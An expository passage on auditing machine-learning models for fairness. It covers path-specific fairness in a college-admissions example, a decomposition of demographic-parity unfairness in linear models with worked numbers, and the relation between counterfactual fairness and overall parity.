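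Chiappa and colleagues use a causal diagram to separate fair from unfair influences. In their example, a college admits students on the basis of qualifications, department and sex, and women apply more often to departments that reject more people. The college might consider differences due to choice of department fair, but not a direct effect of sex. An auditor scores each woman twice, once as she is and once with her sex changed to male but her qualifications and department unchanged. Strong path-specific fairness requires the two sets of scores to have the same distribution. If the model subtracts 0.05 from every woman's score, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.05, whichever departments women choose.

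The check becomes harder if sex has also affected women's qualifications unfairly. The auditor must then estimate what each woman's qualifications would have been without that effect, by taking the value predicted for a similar man and adding the difference between her actual value and the one predicted for a woman like her. This works only if these differences have the same distribution for both sexes. The estimated distributions rarely match exactly, so Chiappa and colleagues use optimal transport to move the differences to a common distribution. The result also depends on which influences the diagram treats as fair. If the college steered women away from some departments, department choice is no longer a fair influence.

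For linear models, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, split unfairness into parts without a full causal diagram. They measure it as the weighted sum of the groups' squared W2 distances to their barycentre, and assume that each group's features are normally distributed. Suppose there are equally many men and women. The model adds 0.06 to men's scores directly, and differences in other features add another 0.04 on average. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.14 for men and 0.10 for women. The total of 0.0029 then has four parts:

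- 0.0009 from the direct effect of sex;
- 0.0004 from the different averages of the other features;
- 0.0012 from the interaction between these two, which push in the same direction;
- 0.0004 from the different spreads.

The interaction can also be negative. If the model subtracted 0.04 from men's scores directly, the average scores would be equal, and with equal spreads the total would be zero. The model would satisfy strong parity by penalising men for their sex. An auditor who sees a total near zero should therefore check whether large direct and indirect effects are cancelling out.

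Generali Lince and colleagues base their method, which matches ranks among people of equal ability, on counterfactual fairness. Researchers disagree about how this criterion relates to overall parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two nearly coincide, but also shows that algorithms that satisfy both can make very different predictions about the same people. Under the causal model of Generali Lince and colleagues, counterfactual fairness is stricter. The reversed ranking satisfies overall parity but not counterfactual fairness, because it gives low scores to the ablest members of one group.

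This version is still subject to the dispute about recorded outcomes, because Generali Lince and colleagues assume that ability is independent of group, a form of "we're all equal". It also needs a lot of data. Their upper bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many people.
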